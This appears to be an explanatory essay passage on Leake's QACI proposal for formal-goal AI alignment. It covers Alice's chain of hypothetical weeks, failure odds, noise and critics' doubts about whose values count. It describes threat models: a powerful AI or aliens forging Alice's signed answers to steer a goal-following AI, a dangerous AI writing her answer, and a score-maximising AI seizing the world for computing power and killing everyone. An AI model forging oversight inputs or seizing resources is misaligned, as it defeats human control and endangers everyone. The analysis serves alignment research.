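Leake and Persson assume that a suitable language exists instead of constructing one. The language would need at least one restriction, because otherwise an answer could refer to its own value and contradict it, as in the question about the opposite of the oracle's answer in Christiano's account of considered judgment. The designers could prevent this by forbidding any chain of answers that leads back to an earlier question, and Leake's own examples contain no such chain.

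### Three intervals in a row

Suppose Alice's interval runs from Monday 1 June to Sunday 7 June. In the real week, she opens the file on Monday, sees noise and goes for a walk. The definition includes three other versions of the same week.

| Version | What Alice finds on Monday | What she stores on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Return a good scoring of actions" | An instruction to use her answer to a new file, containing forty pages of notes and the result of asking whether program P ever stops |
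| B | The forty pages and the word "no" | An instruction to use her answer to a new file, containing a draft scoring function and her doubts about it |
| C | The draft and the doubts | A corrected scoring function, *u* |

Alice wants to use two principles. Program P searches every possible society for one where they conflict, and stops if it finds one. Alice can therefore conclude from the answer "no" that the principles never conflict. No finite search could have established this by checking cases.

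To evaluate answer A, E has to evaluate answer B, which leads to answer C and then to *u*. Alice never remembers another version of the week, but she recognises her own style in the notes and decides how far to trust them, much as the copies do in HCH. No version of her is more than a week older than the real Alice was on the Monday.

Accidents could break a chain. If each interval has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a chain of a thousand succeeds only about 37% of the time. When a character in the dialogue worries that Alice might be hit by a truck, Leake answers that she can send each question to many versions of herself and let later versions ignore any that fail. With three independent attempts at each step, the same chain would succeed more than 99.999% of the time. But the attempts would not be fully independent, because they all start from the same Monday. Different questions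 might keep some versions of Alice away from the truck, but an earthquake on the Wednesday would strike them all.

### Wrong locations and forged answers

The formula includes a vast number of locations that have nothing to do with Alice. Leake hoped that the ones giving random scores would cancel out. Suppose the correct locations hold 1% of the weight, and Alice scores a good action 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. Her scores then favor the good action by 0.008. If a million equally weighted wrong locations give random scores, together they typically contribute a difference of only about 0.0004, so Alice's scores determine which action ranks higher.

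The cancelling fails if many of the wrong locations have the same bias. The formula also gives wrong locations more influence than they might seem to have. N(*u*) adds up to 1 whenever there is any usable answer, so that Alice isn't penalised for answers that are hard to find. But it also adds up to 1 for a wrong location where only one stray text in a trillion happens to be usable.

An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, suggested showing Alice two actions in both orders and counting her preference only if it stays the same. This would remove some of the noise, and she wouldn't have to invent a meaningful number for each action.

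Deliberate forgery is more dangerous. A powerful AI could fill its part of the universe with files that look like Alice's signed answers, and so steer any AI that uses the definition. The signature and the preference for nearby times are meant to prevent this. Leake was less confident about alien civilisations, which resemble the agents that might hide inside a search over all programs. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, aliens could use a quantum device to produce every possible file, including Alice's, each in a different branch.

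Making the file longer wouldn't obviously help. If Alice's file also came from a quantum device, our own branch is just as rare among the branches of our history as the forged one is among the branches of the aliens' history. The observation files might still favour Earth, since they contain real history instead of pure noise, but aliens could try to forge those too. Leake asked for help from someone who understands physics better.

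Leake also hoped that the chain of Alices would work out a decision theory that makes such attacks pointless. The designers could replace the plain average with Rose, a bargaining rule intended to stop scoring functions from gaining by threats. Both ideas assume that Alice's answers still carry a fair share of the weight. The rough sketch acknowledges that hostile programs might control most of the weight before any decision theory could matter.

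### What could go wrong in Alice's week

A day or a week is very little time for moral philosophy. Leake's first description of QACI allowed for longer intervals and for many people working together, possibly by video call. These changes would help, but a longer interval gives accidents more time to happen. And, as in HCH, no single Alice could become an expert.

She would also know almost at once that she was hypothetical, because her file would contain a message instead of the noise in the real one. A character in Leake's dialogue asks whether this might drive her mad. Another claims to be one of the people who understand the situation well enough to do the right thing anyway, since their answer can still affect the real world. The designers could choose such a person, though nobody can test how she would behave on finding a real message.

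Leake's list of open problems includes a worse possibility, for which Leake offered no solution. Somebody might launch a dangerous AI during an interval, and that AI could write the answer itself. The 2012 deliberator works in a sealed room, whereas this Alice has an internet connection and perhaps notes from thousands of earlier versions who have learned a great deal about building AI.

Critics also asked whose answers the AI should use. One wondered whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, had bad values or had good values and made mistakes. A supporter of QACI was 60% confident that almost everybody, including those two, would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough. He added that the people likely to be chosen to give the answers were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The critic replied that people would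 have said the same about Bankman-Fried before his exchange collapsed. He was uncomfortable even with an AI that pursued his own extrapolated wishes, because somebody given control of the universe may not keep the values they had in ordinary life. He wanted a social process that most people could reasonably trust.

Alice could use her answer to set up such a process. Leake expected a reasonable person to ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting on and revising their values, not one that permanently fixes her 2023 tastes. This is a good reply if Alice is reasonable, but the people in the critic's examples might not have been.

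### Whether an AI could use the definition

Orthogonal wanted a goal that would lead a reasoner with unlimited computing power to act well. Researchers would then design a limited AI that came close enough. Nobody can compute the scores, so *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests approximating them with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

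Leake argued that people can already make such guesses. Suppose some mathematics describes a universe that eventually contains a particular boy in a particular room. Without computing any of that universe's history, a reader can guess that the boy is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle. Another character objects that people guess well because they are human, and the reply is that an AI could ask people.

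This fits badly with the rest of the plan. The AI's only goal is a high score for its output, so Leake thought it would take over our world for computing power if it could, and kill everyone in the process. The designers therefore have to seal it off until it produces its single action, so it can't ask anyone questions. However, the language model among its observations could supply much of the same knowledge.

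One reader thought an AI under so many constraints would have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful, and preferred a design whose abilities people could increase gradually. Orthogonal answered a similar concern by pointing out that QACI scores actions instead of whole worlds. A weaker AI might get a good score by writing an advanced textbook or giving advice on how to make the situation less dangerous. It would still have to judge which advice Alice would favour after a long chain of weeks, but it could make a harmless and fairly useful guess.

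The larger gap is still how to build an AI that pursues any formal goal. According to *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023; carado is Leake's username), the plan needs both a formal goal and an AI that takes such a goal as its input. Leake asked people with ideas about the AI to share them privately, fearing that a published method would let somebody else build a dangerous one. The caution is understandable, but it means outsiders can examine only the half of the plan that concerns the goal.

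When Leake announced the organisation in *Orthogonal*, several researchers intended to work there full time. Orthogonal expected to succeed in only a minority of possible futures, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Leake had no formal training in mathematics and took on the formalisation because hardly anyone else would. It isn't clear whether anybody is still developing QACI in 2026.
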